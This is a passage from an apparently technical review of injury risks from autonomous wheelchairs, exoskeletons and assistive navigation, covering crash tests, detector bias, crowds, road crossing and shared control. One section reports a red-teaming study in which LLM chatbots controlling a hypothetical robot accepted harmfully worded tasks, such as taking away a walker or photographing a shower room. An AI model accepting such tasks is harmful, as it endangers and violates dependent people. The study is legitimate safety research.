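Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a machine has about 4.3 times as much at 3.1 m/s as at 1.5 m/s. The 133 kg robot has about 640 joules at 3.1 m/s and 150 joules at 1.5 m/s.

The robot's mass matters much less, as long as the person is free to move. When a robot of mass M hits a free body of mass m at relative speed v, the energy available to deform the two is at most ½μv², where μ = Mm/(M + m). For the 15 kg child, μ is 12.0 kg with the lighter robot and 13.5 kg with the heavier one, an increase of 12%. When Paez-Granados and Billard simulated blows to a child's head, a 20 kg robot produced about 94% of the peak acceleration that a 200 kg robot did.

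When a child is standing against a wall, the chair, the child and the wall have to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. At 1.5 m/s, that is 150 joules, compared with about 15 when the child is free to move. A heavier machine is far more dangerous in this case, which the tests did not include.

According to the abstract of *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, impact risks can be brought below 5% by keeping the speed difference under 1.5 m/s or by using absorbent material. The measurements support the speed limit for serious injuries to the child's head and chest, but not for moderate injuries to the adult's leg, where the risk was still 15% at 1.5 m/s and 8% at 1.0 m/s. Concussion also can't be ruled out, because the child's peak head acceleration at 1.5 m/s was 61.6 g, close to the concussion threshold of 62.4 ± 29 g that Paez-Granados and Billard cite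 for young people.

A limit on the speed *difference* is also much stricter than a limit on the machine's own speed. If someone walks towards a wheelchair at 1.4 m/s, the chair may move at no more than 0.1 m/s. In the earlier example of a half-second detection delay, the chair hit a stationary person at 1.3 m/s, which is within the limit. If that person had been walking towards the chair, the impact would have been well over the limit.

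Padding works by spreading the blow over a longer time. If a softer cover doubles the time in which the head changes speed, the average acceleration halves and the HIC falls to 2 × (½)^2.5, or about 35%, of its earlier value. In the simulations, replacing a nylon cover with a rubber one reduced peak head acceleration by up to 82% and the HIC by up to 93%. These figures are weaker evidence than the crash tests because the team physically tested only nylon and the model includes only the head.

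### The fall after the blow

Every type of impact knocked the dummies over, including those at 1.0 m/s. In 7 of the child dummy's 14 falls, its head hit the concrete hard enough to put the risk of serious injury above 50%. The same happened in one of the adult dummy's three falls.

Driving more slowly did not reliably make the child's fall less dangerous. After the four impacts at 1.0 m/s, the child's risk of serious head injury from hitting the ground ranged from 38% to 62%, although the impacts with the robot were almost harmless. A head that drops freely from a height of one metre lands at 4.4 m/s, however gentle the push. The three worst falls followed chest impacts at 3.1 m/s or slightly more, which threw the child forward. The mildest fall followed a leg impact at 3.1 m/s, when the child folded onto the robot and lost speed before reaching the floor.

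Dummies cannot take a step to catch themselves. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming may well stay upright, while someone who already walks with difficulty may not. The tests therefore show how bad a fall can be but not how likely a person is to fall. For frail bystanders, that likelihood may matter more than anything in the table above.

The robot's response after contact also affects the risk of injury. In *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*, Paez-Granados, Gonon and colleagues (2020) simulated carrying on, braking hard, and using a controller that tries to reduce the contact force to zero. Hard braking made injury less likely than the force-reducing controller did, but they warn that an abrupt halt can provoke abrupt reactions from other people nearby.

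### Contact limits made for factory workers

Since 2016, the specification ISO/TS 15066 has set contact limits for collaborative robots, the industrial arms that share a workspace with people. It lists a pain threshold for each part of the body, and the robot has to move slowly enough to keep its contact force below that threshold. Paez-Granados and colleagues used these thresholds in their pedestrian simulations because they had no better values. They divided the peak force by the threshold and treated any result above 1 as unsafe. They state that the thresholds apply to healthy adults and would not be valid for children.

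The same force accelerates a lighter head more, and the simulations used 2.7 kg for a young child's head and 4.54 kg for an adult's, a ratio of about 1.7. Injury measurements are also scarce. According to *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers have studied pain and injury mostly with cadavers and other stand-ins for the body, along with some volunteers. There is so little data on children that Paez-Granados and Billard had to scale down adult curves. Their adult dummy also represented many adults poorly. By the fracture model they used, women under 40 are about 1.7 times as likely as men of that age to break a shin bone, and the risk rises again after 70.

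Pain is also the wrong measure for some people. A person with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing in a leg whose bones have thinned from years of disuse. A push that causes no pain can still topple someone who is unsteady, and a limit on contact force does not account for that risk.

Car-safety rules don't fill the gap, because regulators base their pedestrian tests on vehicles travelling faster than 30 km/h.

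### Injuries to the rider

Slowing down protects bystanders in a collision, but it does little for a rider whose chair goes over an edge. In *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls*, Erickson, Hosseini and colleagues (2016) drove a powered wheelchair carrying an adult dummy off a raised platform and used a handful of these drives to check a computer model. They then simulated 54 drives at three speeds up to 1.34 m/s, three approach angles and drops of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres, each with and without a lap belt. The chair tipped in 16 of the 27 simulated drives with the belt on. Higher drops and shallower angles made tipping more likely, but speed had no significant effect.

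Geometry explains most of why a wheelchair tips at a drop-off. When the chair meets the edge at a shallow angle, the wheels on one side drop first. If the wheels are a distance w apart and the drop is h, the chair leans by arcsin(h/w). It tips once the lean exceeds arctan(w/2H), where H is the height of the centre of mass. With w = 0.6 metres and H = 0.65 metres, it tips beyond about 25 degrees. A drop of 0.2 metres gives a lean of 19 degrees, and a drop of 0.3 metres gives 30. Neither formula depends on speed, so a chair whose sensors miss an edge can tip over even when moving very slowly. In the simulations, the chair tipped even from 0.2 metres at the shallowest angle, probably because a falling chair leans past the angle at which it would come to rest.

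The average Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score was 610 without the belt and 29 with it. Five of the unbelted drives exceeded 1,000, a level associated with severe head injury. Unbelted dummies also fell forwards out of chairs that stayed upright. Erickson and colleagues caution that a belt can count as a restraint, which raises ethical and legal questions.

The drops in that study were high. Corfman, Cooper and colleagues (2003) tested wheelchairs carrying a dummy on obstacles that users commonly meet in and around a medical centre. *Tips and falls during electric-powered wheelchair driving* reports only 9 falls in 1,700 trials. In another 88 trials the dummy lurched forwards or sideways but stayed in the seat, and no chair tipped over completely. Seat belts and legrests affected the results, but driving at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s did not.

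Cooper and colleagues (1998), in *Braking Electric-Powered Wheelchairs*, stopped eight powered chairs in different ways and measured the effect on a dummy rider. Switching off the power stopped the chairs in 0.89 metres on average, compared with 1.66 metres for releasing the joystick. Switching off the power was also the most abrupt method, and the dummy fell out most often when it had neither belt nor legrests. An automatic emergency stop that cuts the power would therefore protect the person in front but endanger an unbelted rider.

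A belt does not protect a hand or foot that sticks out from the chair and gets trapped against a door frame. Low speed helps only a little, because the motors can keep pushing after contact and a rider without feeling in the limb may not notice.

### Injuries on record

Most recorded injuries are milder than the crash tests might suggest. In *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth (2023) reviewed a year of incident reports from 33 Australian care homes with about 2,210 residents and found 55 incidents with powered wheelchairs and scooters, including 32 collisions, 13 falls and 3 tips. Thirty caused minor injuries, nearly all of them breaks in the skin, often where a hand, arm or leg had caught a table, bed, wall or door. Five involved hitting another person. Nobody died, and the two most serious cases were suspected fractures in residents who were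 getting on or off the device.

These homes have even floors and wide doorways, and broader figures are worse. US hospital emergency departments treated more than 100,000 wheelchair-related injuries in 2003, mostly from tips and falls. *SWADAPT1*, a pilot study of a driving-assistance module, cites estimates that people in powered chairs make up about 10% of wheelchair users but account for 25% of accidents. SCIRE Project's *Falls, Accidents, Repair and Maintenance Issues With Adverse Effects* summarises a survey of 759 people with spinal cord injuries, in which almost 20% reported a wheelchair-related fall in the past year and 10.4% reported an injury.

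All of these figures count injuries from any cause, and most of the chairs had no autonomy. Dickson and colleagues' categories describe what happened, such as a collision or a fall, so they would not show whether a chair had been steering itself. The figures give a baseline for ordinary driving, but they can't be used to calculate the injury rate of a learned controller. Simulation doesn't supply that rate either. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, uses the crash tests to estimate the cost of injuries, but its simulated rate of contact with pedestrians is not calibrated against real deployments.

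In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) followed 161 veterans and assigned 78 of them to take an exoskeleton home for four months. Eleven fractures occurred in the whole trial. Nine came from wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities without the exoskeleton. The other two were heel fractures that appeared when participants first stood and stepped in the device. Neither involved a fall, and both may have existed beforehand. After the team added foot X-rays to the screening, no more device-related fractures occurred. The trial had already excluded people with very low bone density or an earlier leg fracture, and participants used the device for only 86 minutes a week on average, with a trained companion.

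Exoskeletons can break a user's bones without a fall, which wheelchairs don't do. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant broke both heels within the first three sessions, possibly because the bones were too fragile for the force of the foot landing. Researchers often assume that misalignment between the device and the leg causes such fractures, according to *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, a review of robot-assisted walking. If they are right, a controller could time every step correctly and still put a harmful load on the bone.

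Milder harm is much more common. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a study of the ABLE exoskeleton, reported 81 adverse events in 242 sessions, mostly skin damage and pain. Assessors attributed eight of them to the device, and there were no falls or fractures. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* reported 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with the same exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with conventional leg braces.

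*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes the closest thing to an injury from a machine's own decision, a set of falls in one trial. Two participants fell three times in total because of "mechanical programming errors" in the exoskeleton, and an overhead tether caught them. A third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. None of these falls came from a learned component's statistical error. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* describes what appears to be the same trial but attributes only one participant's fall to programming. It also found that only 36 of 87 studies gave any information on adverse effects.

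## Which conditions make a learned decision dangerous?

A detector's error rate is an average over the conditions in which its developers measured it. If a condition c, such as low sun or a crowded lobby, makes up a share P(c) of the test images, the overall rate of missed detections is

P(miss) = Σ P(c) · P(miss | c),

where the sum runs over all the conditions in the test. Suppose that a wheelchair's detector misses 2% of people in ordinary indoor light and 20% of people against low sun, and that 5% of the test images show low sun. The average is then 2.9%. A rider who spends half of the journey home driving towards the evening sun gets a miss rate of 11% from the same detector.

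This is a mild case of distribution shift, because the test included low sun and only the proportions changed. If the test had included no low sun, nobody would know the miss rate on the way home. The operator of an airport chair can keep it inside one terminal, where the conditions are familiar, but the maker of a chair that somebody uses all day has much less control over the conditions.

Some conditions make each error more harmful without making errors more frequent. Examples are a nearby road and a user who can't see whether the machine is right.

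### Sunlight, glass and holes in the ground

Many depth cameras project infrared light and measure what comes back. Sunlight also contains infrared and can drown out the projected light, leaving patches of the image without a distance. Mandel and colleagues found that the consumer-grade depth cameras on the DFKI chair were limited in strong direct sunlight, and they recommend combining several kinds of sensor outdoors. A closed glass door can look like open space to lidar, because most of the laser light passes through clean glass. Ultrasound bounces off glass, which is one reason to combine sensors, as the LUCI system does.

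A lidar that scans a horizontal plane near the floor detects a table's legs but not its top, which may be level with the rider's chest. To address this, the DFKI team stacked several outlines of the wheelchair, each with its own safety zone, and checked every layer for obstacles at that height.

Holes and kerbs are harder to detect because a horizontal laser beam passes straight over them. A camera that looks down at the floor also misses part of the lower ground, because the edge of the drop hides it. If the camera is at height h and the ground drops by D at a distance d, the hidden strip is d·D/h long. For a camera 0.8 metres up and a 0.2-metre drop 2.2 metres away (the stopping distance in the earlier example), that is 0.55 metres. The chair's map has no readings for this strip, but it may also have none for a patch of floor in glaring sunlight. If the software treats missing readings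 as a hole, the chair will brake on sunny pavements, but if it treats them as clear ground, the chair may drive off a kerb. The DFKI chair keeps a separate map of holes, but Mandel and colleagues say hole detection still needs work before outdoor use.

Learned components that classify the ground from ordinary images aren't yet reliable enough to fill this gap. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about street images. It did best on vehicles and pedestrians, but it detected 24% of surface hazards and 17% of construction zones.

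*Passable for Whom?* (2026) describes a detector of pavement barriers that correctly identified 84% of surface problems and 75% of obstacles. It recognised only two of six missing kerb ramps, but with so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Increasing the training data from 8,400 to 14,900 scenes raised identification accuracy from about 74% to about 80%, and a further increase to 18,100 brought no benefit.

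### Narrow doorways and cluttered homes

A wheelchair 65 cm wide has 7.5 cm to spare on either side in an 80 cm doorway. If the planner must keep 10 cm clear on each side, it finds no route into the room. If an engineer reduces the margin to 5 cm, the planner finds a route, but a bag that sticks out 10 cm on one side will hit the door frame. A margin large enough to protect the bag would block the route again.

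A learned decision can also be dangerous when the software relies on the wrong sensor position or an outdated map. Narin and colleagues point out that a sensor fixed to the seat or footrest moves whenever the rider adjusts the seat, and that commercial wheelchairs typically don't report the seat's position to other software. If the seat tilts by 5 degrees and the software doesn't correct for it, a point on the floor 3 metres ahead appears about 26 cm too high or too low, so a flat floor can be mistaken for a step or a hole. Similarly, a map that was right last month may show free space where there is now a table.

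One remedy is a safety margin that shrinks as the chair slows. The DFKI chair computes its safety zones from its current speed, the driving command and the uncertainty in its speed. With the half-second delay and gentle braking used earlier, a chair moving at 0.3 m/s needs only about 20 cm to stop, so it can approach a door frame closely without much risk. The bag is still a problem because the zones start from an outline that doesn't include it. Narin and colleagues suggest putting some of the equipment in the building instead. Most wheelchair users spend much of their time in a few places, and tilting the seat doesn't move a sensor mounted on a wall.

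### Who gets missed?

The street-image model in *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation* had its highest accuracy, 95%, on stairs, but its F1 score for stairs was only 0.18. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed hazards and false detections. The model mostly predicted that there were no stairs. If stairs appear in one image out of 20, a model that always predicts "no stairs" is 95% accurate but never detects any.

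A high overall detection rate can hide a poor rate for a small group of people. Suppose 2% of the people in a test use wheelchairs, and a detector finds 60% of them and 95% of everyone else. It finds 94.3% of people overall, which looks fine. On a hospital ward where 30% of people use wheelchairs, the same detector finds 84.5% of people overall.

There is fairly strong evidence that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults, though it comes from road vehicles and somewhat older detectors. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images and found that they missed children more often by an average of about 20 percentage points. The overall gap was about 1 point between men and women and less than half a point between people with light and dark skin, but at night the detectors missed women more often than men. The study left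 out anyone who was less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the detectors were missing children in plain view. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors did clearly worse on children.

Size is probably part of the reason. A person of height H at distance Z is f·H/Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A one-metre child 5 metres away is therefore as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult 9 metres away. A detector that needs people to be at least that tall in the image will find the adult at 9 metres but the child only at 5. That is too late for the wheelchair in the earlier example, which needed 5.3 metres to avoid somebody walking towards it. A higher-resolution camera or a lower speed would help.

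*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors missed people significantly more often if any of their joints were hidden, if they were seen from the side or if their legs were together. People with their legs together are often standing still, such as when waiting in a corridor. A hospital bed may hide all but the head and shoulders of a patient behind it, much as parked cars partly hid pedestrians in that study.

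Results for people with mobility aids are more mixed. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park and trained seven detectors to tell nine categories apart. The table gives the three best detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses someone, raises a false alarm, draws a poorly fitting box around a person or chooses the wrong category.

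| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without an aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Person with a cane | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Average of all nine categories | 49.5 | 49.4 | 47.4 |

A cane is thin, and the detectors often labelled its user as an ordinary pedestrian, so the low scores for canes don't mean that the detectors missed nine out of ten cane users. The laser-based detector in *DROW* (2016) similarly confused walkers with wheelchairs, but did much better when the category didn't count. As with the mislabelled cyclist in the earlier example, such an error matters only if the planner uses the label, for instance to decide how long to wait or how much room to leave.

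Many wheelchair projects avoid the confusion by using a single category. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026), for example, restricts its detector to the class "person". Its planner therefore can't distinguish someone who walks with a cane and can't step aside quickly from the other people ahead.

Better training data seems to improve detection of people who use mobility aids. In *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2024), Sharma, Hade and Tian trained five detectors on images in which 942 of the 5,932 marked people had wheelchairs, walkers, crutches or similar aids. All five scored higher on this group than on any other, perhaps because the aids have regular shapes. The best detector scored 0.68 for people with aids and 0.48 for adults classed as non-vulnerable. However, all five often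 failed to detect anyone against a dark background.

The images for that study came mainly from the internet. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) stresses that wheelchairs vary in appearance and offers 467 photographs purely for testing. The *PMMA* results also need care, because the actors were graduate students who don't use mobility aids and the camera was on a 4-metre pole. Neither study measured how often a camera at wheelchair height misses another wheelchair user in a corridor, which is the number a hospital would need.

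### Crowds and the frozen robot

People react to a robot, which makes their movements hard to predict close to it, where prediction matters most. A network trained on recordings of pedestrians learns how people walk when no wheelchair is coming. Its predictions work well enough at a distance, because people haven't reacted to the chair yet. Close to the chair, people step aside, slow down or wave it through, and the training data contains few examples of this.

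A cautious planner allows for the uncertainty by avoiding everywhere a person might be. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a 65 cm wide chair, with a gap of 1.5 metres between them. If the planner widens each person's possible position by 0.25 metres to either side for every second it looks ahead, the predicted gap after t seconds is 1.5 − 0.5t metres. Beyond 1.7 seconds the predicted gap is narrower than the chair, so the planner finds no path and stops, even though the real gap may never have closed. In a steady stream of people, somebody is always more than 1.7 seconds away, so the chair remains stopped.

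Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that better prediction of each individual doesn't solve it. If three people fill a corridor from wall to wall, even a perfect forecast of where they would walk on their own leaves no room for the chair. People get past each other in such places because each gives way a little, and a planner has to model this cooperation to find a path.

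Safety margins around people can leave a robot little room to move in a crowd. The *Hybrid Multi-Goal* wheelchair surrounds each person with an ellipse whose half-lengths are at least 0.5 and 0.4 metres, which gives a minimum area of 0.63 square metres. This is a sensible margin for its position errors, which were mostly within 10 cm and at worst about 18 cm. But at one person per square metre, even the smallest ellipses would cover up to 63% of the floor, not counting the space the chair itself needs. At two people per square metre, their total area would be larger than the floor.

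*Frozone* (2020) puts dense indoor crowds at up to two people per square metre and states that freezing is hard to avoid above a certain density unless people cooperate. Its own method, meant for moderate crowds of up to one person per square metre, predicts which pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steers round the zone they are about to form. Other planners predict the robot's and pedestrians' paths jointly, so that each can give way to the other. Joint prediction helps little when people are standing and talking. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that asked for room by speaking, drawing in its arm or touching people lightly.

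All these remedies except steering round the crowd rely on bystanders making way. A blind person may not know which way to step, and someone on crutches may not be able to step in time. A planner that has learned from healthy pedestrians that people always make room could drive at someone who can't. It would be safer for the chair to move into a gap only after it has observed people making way.

Crowds can also block a robot's view. Arreghini and colleagues note that their chair may fail to detect a user calling it from far away if other people are in between. *Getting Robots Unfrozen* adds that a dense crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to locate itself, so a robot that is stuck may also lose track of its position. The paper's remedy includes choosing where to move and where to point the camera to bring landmarks back into view.

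### Crossing a road

At a road, the other party in a collision is a car. Grigioni, Corradini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Road-Crossing by Autonomous Wheelchairs*, part of the REXASI-PRO project, derive a condition for crossing a one-way road without traffic lights. A wheelchair moving at speed v_w needs t = l/v_w seconds to cross a road of width l. A car with speed v_c and constant acceleration a_c must not reach the crossing point in that time, so its distance d_c has to satisfy

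d_c > v_c·t + ½·a_c·t².

Crossing a 6-metre road at 1.5 m/s takes 4 seconds. A car at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 55.6 metres in that time, so it must be at least 56 metres away when the crossing starts. If the car is accelerating at 1 m/s², the distance rises to about 64 metres.

Grigioni and colleagues think the assumption of steady motion is probably over-cautious, since a driver would brake in an emergency and the chair would speed up. But the condition also assumes that the chair is already moving at full speed and has no length. A chair 1.1 metres long that starts from rest and accelerates at 0.5 m/s² needs 6.2 seconds to get its rear wheels off the road, so a car travelling at 50 km/h has to be about 87 metres away when the chair sets off. The sensors have to detect the car at that distance, but the range sensors in the team's experiment reached 10 metres, which the car covers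 in 0.7 seconds.

For the experiment, the team replaced the condition with a simpler danger score,

g = (v̂ + 0.1·â) / log(d_c + 0.6),

where v̂ and â are the car's speed and acceleration, rescaled so that very low values count as zero and very high values are capped. A score above a chosen threshold means "don't cross". The score leaves out the width of the road and the speed of the chair, so a threshold that suits one crossing may not suit another. The formula as printed also becomes negative when the car is less than 0.4 metres away, which would count as safe.

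Three small wheeled robots stood in for the car, the wheelchair and a drone that gives the wheelchair a second view. The car robot drove towards the other two, which stayed still. The wheelchair robot had a camera and four infrared range sensors, and the drone robot had a camera on a raised arm. YOLO detected the car robot in the camera images, though it classified it as a motorcycle, and the software estimated the distance from the robot's size in the image. A motion-tracking system supplied the true positions.

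The team combined the sensors in three ways: averaging the three distances before computing the danger score, averaging the three danger scores, and taking a majority vote of the three decisions. The table shows the results for one of the experiments. Subtracting the first column from 100% gives the percentage of danger missed.

| Basis of the decision | Dangerous moments recognised | Warnings that were justified |
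|---|---|---|
| Range sensors | 89% | 99% |
| Wheelchair camera | 100% | 59% |
| Drone camera | 63% | 32% |
| Averaged distances | 91% | 95% |
| Averaged danger scores | 78% | 96% |
| Majority vote | 50% | 38% |

Averaging the distances worked best, which supports the usual advice to combine sensor data early, but it gained only two points over the range sensors alone. The majority vote did much worse than the range sensors. If the wheelchair camera had recognised every dangerous moment, the vote would have recognised at least 89%, because the camera and the range sensors would have formed a majority whenever the range sensors were right. The discrepancy probably arises because the cameras' scores cover only the moments when they had found the car. They lost it against the laboratory background when it was far away, so they couldn't vote for danger at those moments.

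Extra sensors help only if the software distinguishes "no car" from "no information". The test was a proof of concept with one approaching robot on an indoor floor, and it gives no error rate for real traffic. Grigioni and colleagues plan to add several vehicles, glare, darkness and rain.

Traffic lights can take over part of the task. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a light that detects pedestrians with a thermal camera and extends the green phase for those who need it. It cites an average of 7.9 extra seconds for 95% of visually impaired pedestrians, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 110 metres. The label matters here because if the system mistakes someone who needs more time for an ordinary pedestrian, they get only the ordinary green phase. To guard against missed detections, the system assumes after a single detection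 that the person is still on the crossing.

### Instructions that sound harmless

Some developers use a large language model to turn a spoken request into a plan for a robot. Even if the sensors work perfectly, the robot may do something dangerous because the model has accepted a harmful request. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, using four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and a vision system, gave it a list of harmful and ordinary tasks, and asked it to rate how acceptable and how difficult each one was.

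HuggingChat (running Llama 2) accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) eight, Gemini three and Copilot (GPT-4) one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was to take away a person's mobility aid without permission.

The prompt's wording probably explains much of this. It described tasks by the objects to move, and moving a walker into a corner sounds like tidying up. Similarly, all four chatbots rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Taking away a walker endangers a person who depends on it even if the robot never touches anyone, because they may be stranded or may fall trying to walk without it.

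Azeem and colleagues also count it as a failure when a chatbot rates a harmful task as feasible. This is weaker evidence, since blackmail is feasible and a model can say so without agreeing to take part. The team ran each prompt once, no robot carried out a task, and newer models have replaced all four chatbots. The study is good evidence that a model can miss this kind of harm, but it doesn't show how often current models do.

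Asking the chatbots explicitly whether a task was acceptable made them stop more of the harmful ones, which is a cheap partial remedy. For mobility aids, Azeem and colleagues want a firmer rule that the robot may move one only with the user's permission. A developer can also restrict what the language component is able to request. On the DFKI chair, with its fixed commands and keypad confirmation, a misunderstood sentence can at worst propose the wrong room. (Misread joystick movements and other signals of intent raise separate problems, which come up under shared control.)

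### Advice that the user cannot check

A sighted person can look up to check a phone's advice that the road is clear. A blind person can listen for traffic but may not hear a quiet electric car or a silent cyclist. If p is the probability that the advice is wrong and c is the probability that the user notices the error in time, the probability of acting on wrong advice is p(1 − c). When 1% of the advice is wrong, a user who catches 95% of the errors acts on wrong advice once in every 2,000 instructions. With the same software, a user who catches 20% does so once in every 125, which is 16 times as often.

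This difference between users should affect when the machine gives advice. It should tell the user to go only if p(1 − c)H < W, where p is the probability that "go" is wrong, c is the probability that the user catches the error, H is the harm from a wrong "go" and W is the cost of waiting. For the second user, p must be 16 times lower before the system recommends crossing. Developers who set the confidence threshold in tests with sighted people will set it too low for this user.

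A smart cane's silence can also mislead, because its user can't tell whether the way is clear or the camera has missed something. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) reports that, in controlled indoor light, the cane's camera recognised people in 91% of encounters, doorways in 79% and potted plants in 68%. The cane itself may still touch a pot that the camera missed, which gives the user a second check that a purely spoken assistant lacks.

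Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from a review of 417 publications that many assistants for blind people fail because their designers assumed users could verify the output and recover from mistakes. In one study they cite, ChatGPT's live video chat was less reliable for blind participants in moving scenes than in static ones. In a test they cite, GPT-4o often gave wrong short-range directions when it should have said that it didn't have enough evidence.

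Hu and colleagues would tie signs of uncertainty, such as a blocked view or an unstable position estimate, to a fixed cautious response. The assistant might pause, ask the user to point the camera elsewhere, suggest a safer route or call in a human helper. At a crossing without signals, it would never give a definite "go" unless it could assess the traffic reliably. They would also judge such systems by the rate of unsafe instructions rather than by travel time. This is a design framework, and they haven't yet tested it in long-term use. It also depends on the system's ability to detect its own uncertainty, and a detector that has missed a cyclist altogether may give no sign of uncertainty.

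## What goes wrong when the user and the machine share control?

*Shared control* combines the user's command with the machine's own. It suits people who can drive a wheelchair most of the time but sometimes misjudge a doorway or can't hold the joystick steady. It also adds a source of error, because the machine often has to infer what the user wants, and it can get that wrong even when it has detected every obstacle.

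In the simplest arrangement, the user steers and the machine only brakes, so it doesn't need information about where the user is going. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) tested a system of this kind. When a stereo camera detects an object within 70 cm, or about 40 cm in front of the footrests, the software blocks the joystick directions that lead towards it. If the chair stays blocked for about two seconds, a spoken prompt suggests a way round, such as "try turning left".

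At the other extreme, the machine drives and the user can interrupt. The DFKI chair, for example, stops when the rider lets go of the joystick. How and colleagues also describe an earlier chair, the Collaborative Wheelchair Assistant, that followed preset paths. Its rider could push the joystick to steer around an unexpected obstacle, and the chair then returned itself to the path.

Other designs blend the two commands:

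u = (1 − α)·u_user + α·u_machine.

Here u is the speed and turning rate sent to the motors, and α is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. If the rider's input is 1 m/s, the machine's input is 0.4 m/s and α is 0.25, the chair moves at 0.85 m/s.

An engineer can fix α in advance or let it vary. It might rise as the chair gets closer to an obstacle, or as the software becomes more confident about the destination. The *CoNav Chair* instead blends the two planned paths rather than the two commands, and gives the user's path a weight that grows with k, the number of joystick inputs within a set period. The printed formula, 1 − e^k, is negative for every positive k, so it probably lacks a minus sign. With 1 − e^(−k), one input would give the user's path 63% of the weight and three inputs would give it 95%. A rider with a tremor might therefore get nearly full control by accident.

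Blending can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If a pillar stands straight ahead and the rider steers 20 degrees left while the machine steers 20 degrees right, averaging the two commands sends the rider into the pillar. The CoNav controller guards against this by checking for obstacles again as it follows the blended path.

### Guessing where the rider wants to go

Software can estimate the rider's destination with Bayes' rule. After n joystick samples u₁ to uₙ, the probability that the rider wants destination A is

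P(A | u₁, …, uₙ) ∝ P(A) · P(u₁ | A) · … · P(uₙ | A).

P(A) is the probability, before the joystick moved, that the rider wants A, and P(u | A) is the probability of a given joystick sample u if the rider wants A. The software does the same calculation for every destination on its list and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplying the samples' probabilities assumes that the samples are independent once the destination is known.

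Suppose a corridor forks towards a kitchen and a bathroom, and the rider is equally likely to want either. Each joystick sample favours the kitchen by 60 to 40, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the software treats five samples as independent, it calculates odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% probability that the rider wants the kitchen. But if all five samples come from the same tremor, they amount to one piece of evidence, so the odds should be only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

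This can easily happen, because joysticks are sampled much faster than hands move. The assistance module in *SWADAPT1* handles 50 commands a second, so five samples take a tenth of a second. A tremor that goes back and forth five times a second pushes the joystick to one side for about that long. The software's confidence in the kitchen could become high during one half of the tremor cycle and drop during the other. Averaging over a whole cycle would remove most of the effect, but the extra 0.2-second delay would add 33 cm to the stopping distance at 6 km/h.

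The error matters more if the machine's confidence sets its share of control, α. If α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely destination, the machine gets no control at 50% and full control at 100%. Mistaking 60% for 88% raises α from 0.2 to about 0.77.

Habits can mislead the software too. If the rider went to the kitchen on nine of ten previous trips, five independent samples that each favour the bathroom by 60 to 40 still leave the kitchen ahead, at 54%. The machine is most likely to steer the wrong way on an unusual trip, such as an urgent one to the bathroom.

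The rider may also want something that isn't on the list of destinations. *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (Zhou, Menassa and Kamat, 2025) gives the examples of waiting for an airport crowd to clear and stopping to talk to somebody in a hospital. The calculation divides all the probability among the listed destinations, so it can give one of them a high probability even when the rider wants none of them. Adding "somewhere else" to the list helps, provided the machine then leaves the steering to the rider.

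People who can't use a joystick may have to rely on noisier signals. Zhou and colleagues used a Bayesian method to decode intended movement from electrical activity measured at the scalp. In a test on 16 hours of recordings from four people, with training data accumulating over sessions, its error was 72% lower than that of the comparison methods. The task was to follow a target and didn't involve a wheelchair. They also note that small electrode shifts, tiredness and changes in attention make the signals drift. Drift can bias many samples in the same direction, so treating them as independent would again make the software overconfident.

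### Fighting the machine and trusting it too much

Once the machine has selected the wrong destination, the rider may not be able to correct it. Suppose the machine's share of control, α, is 0.77 and it commands a right turn at 30% of the maximum rate. Even if the rider pushes the joystick fully left, the two commands cancel out (0.23 × 100 − 0.77 × 30 ≈ 0) and the chair goes straight.

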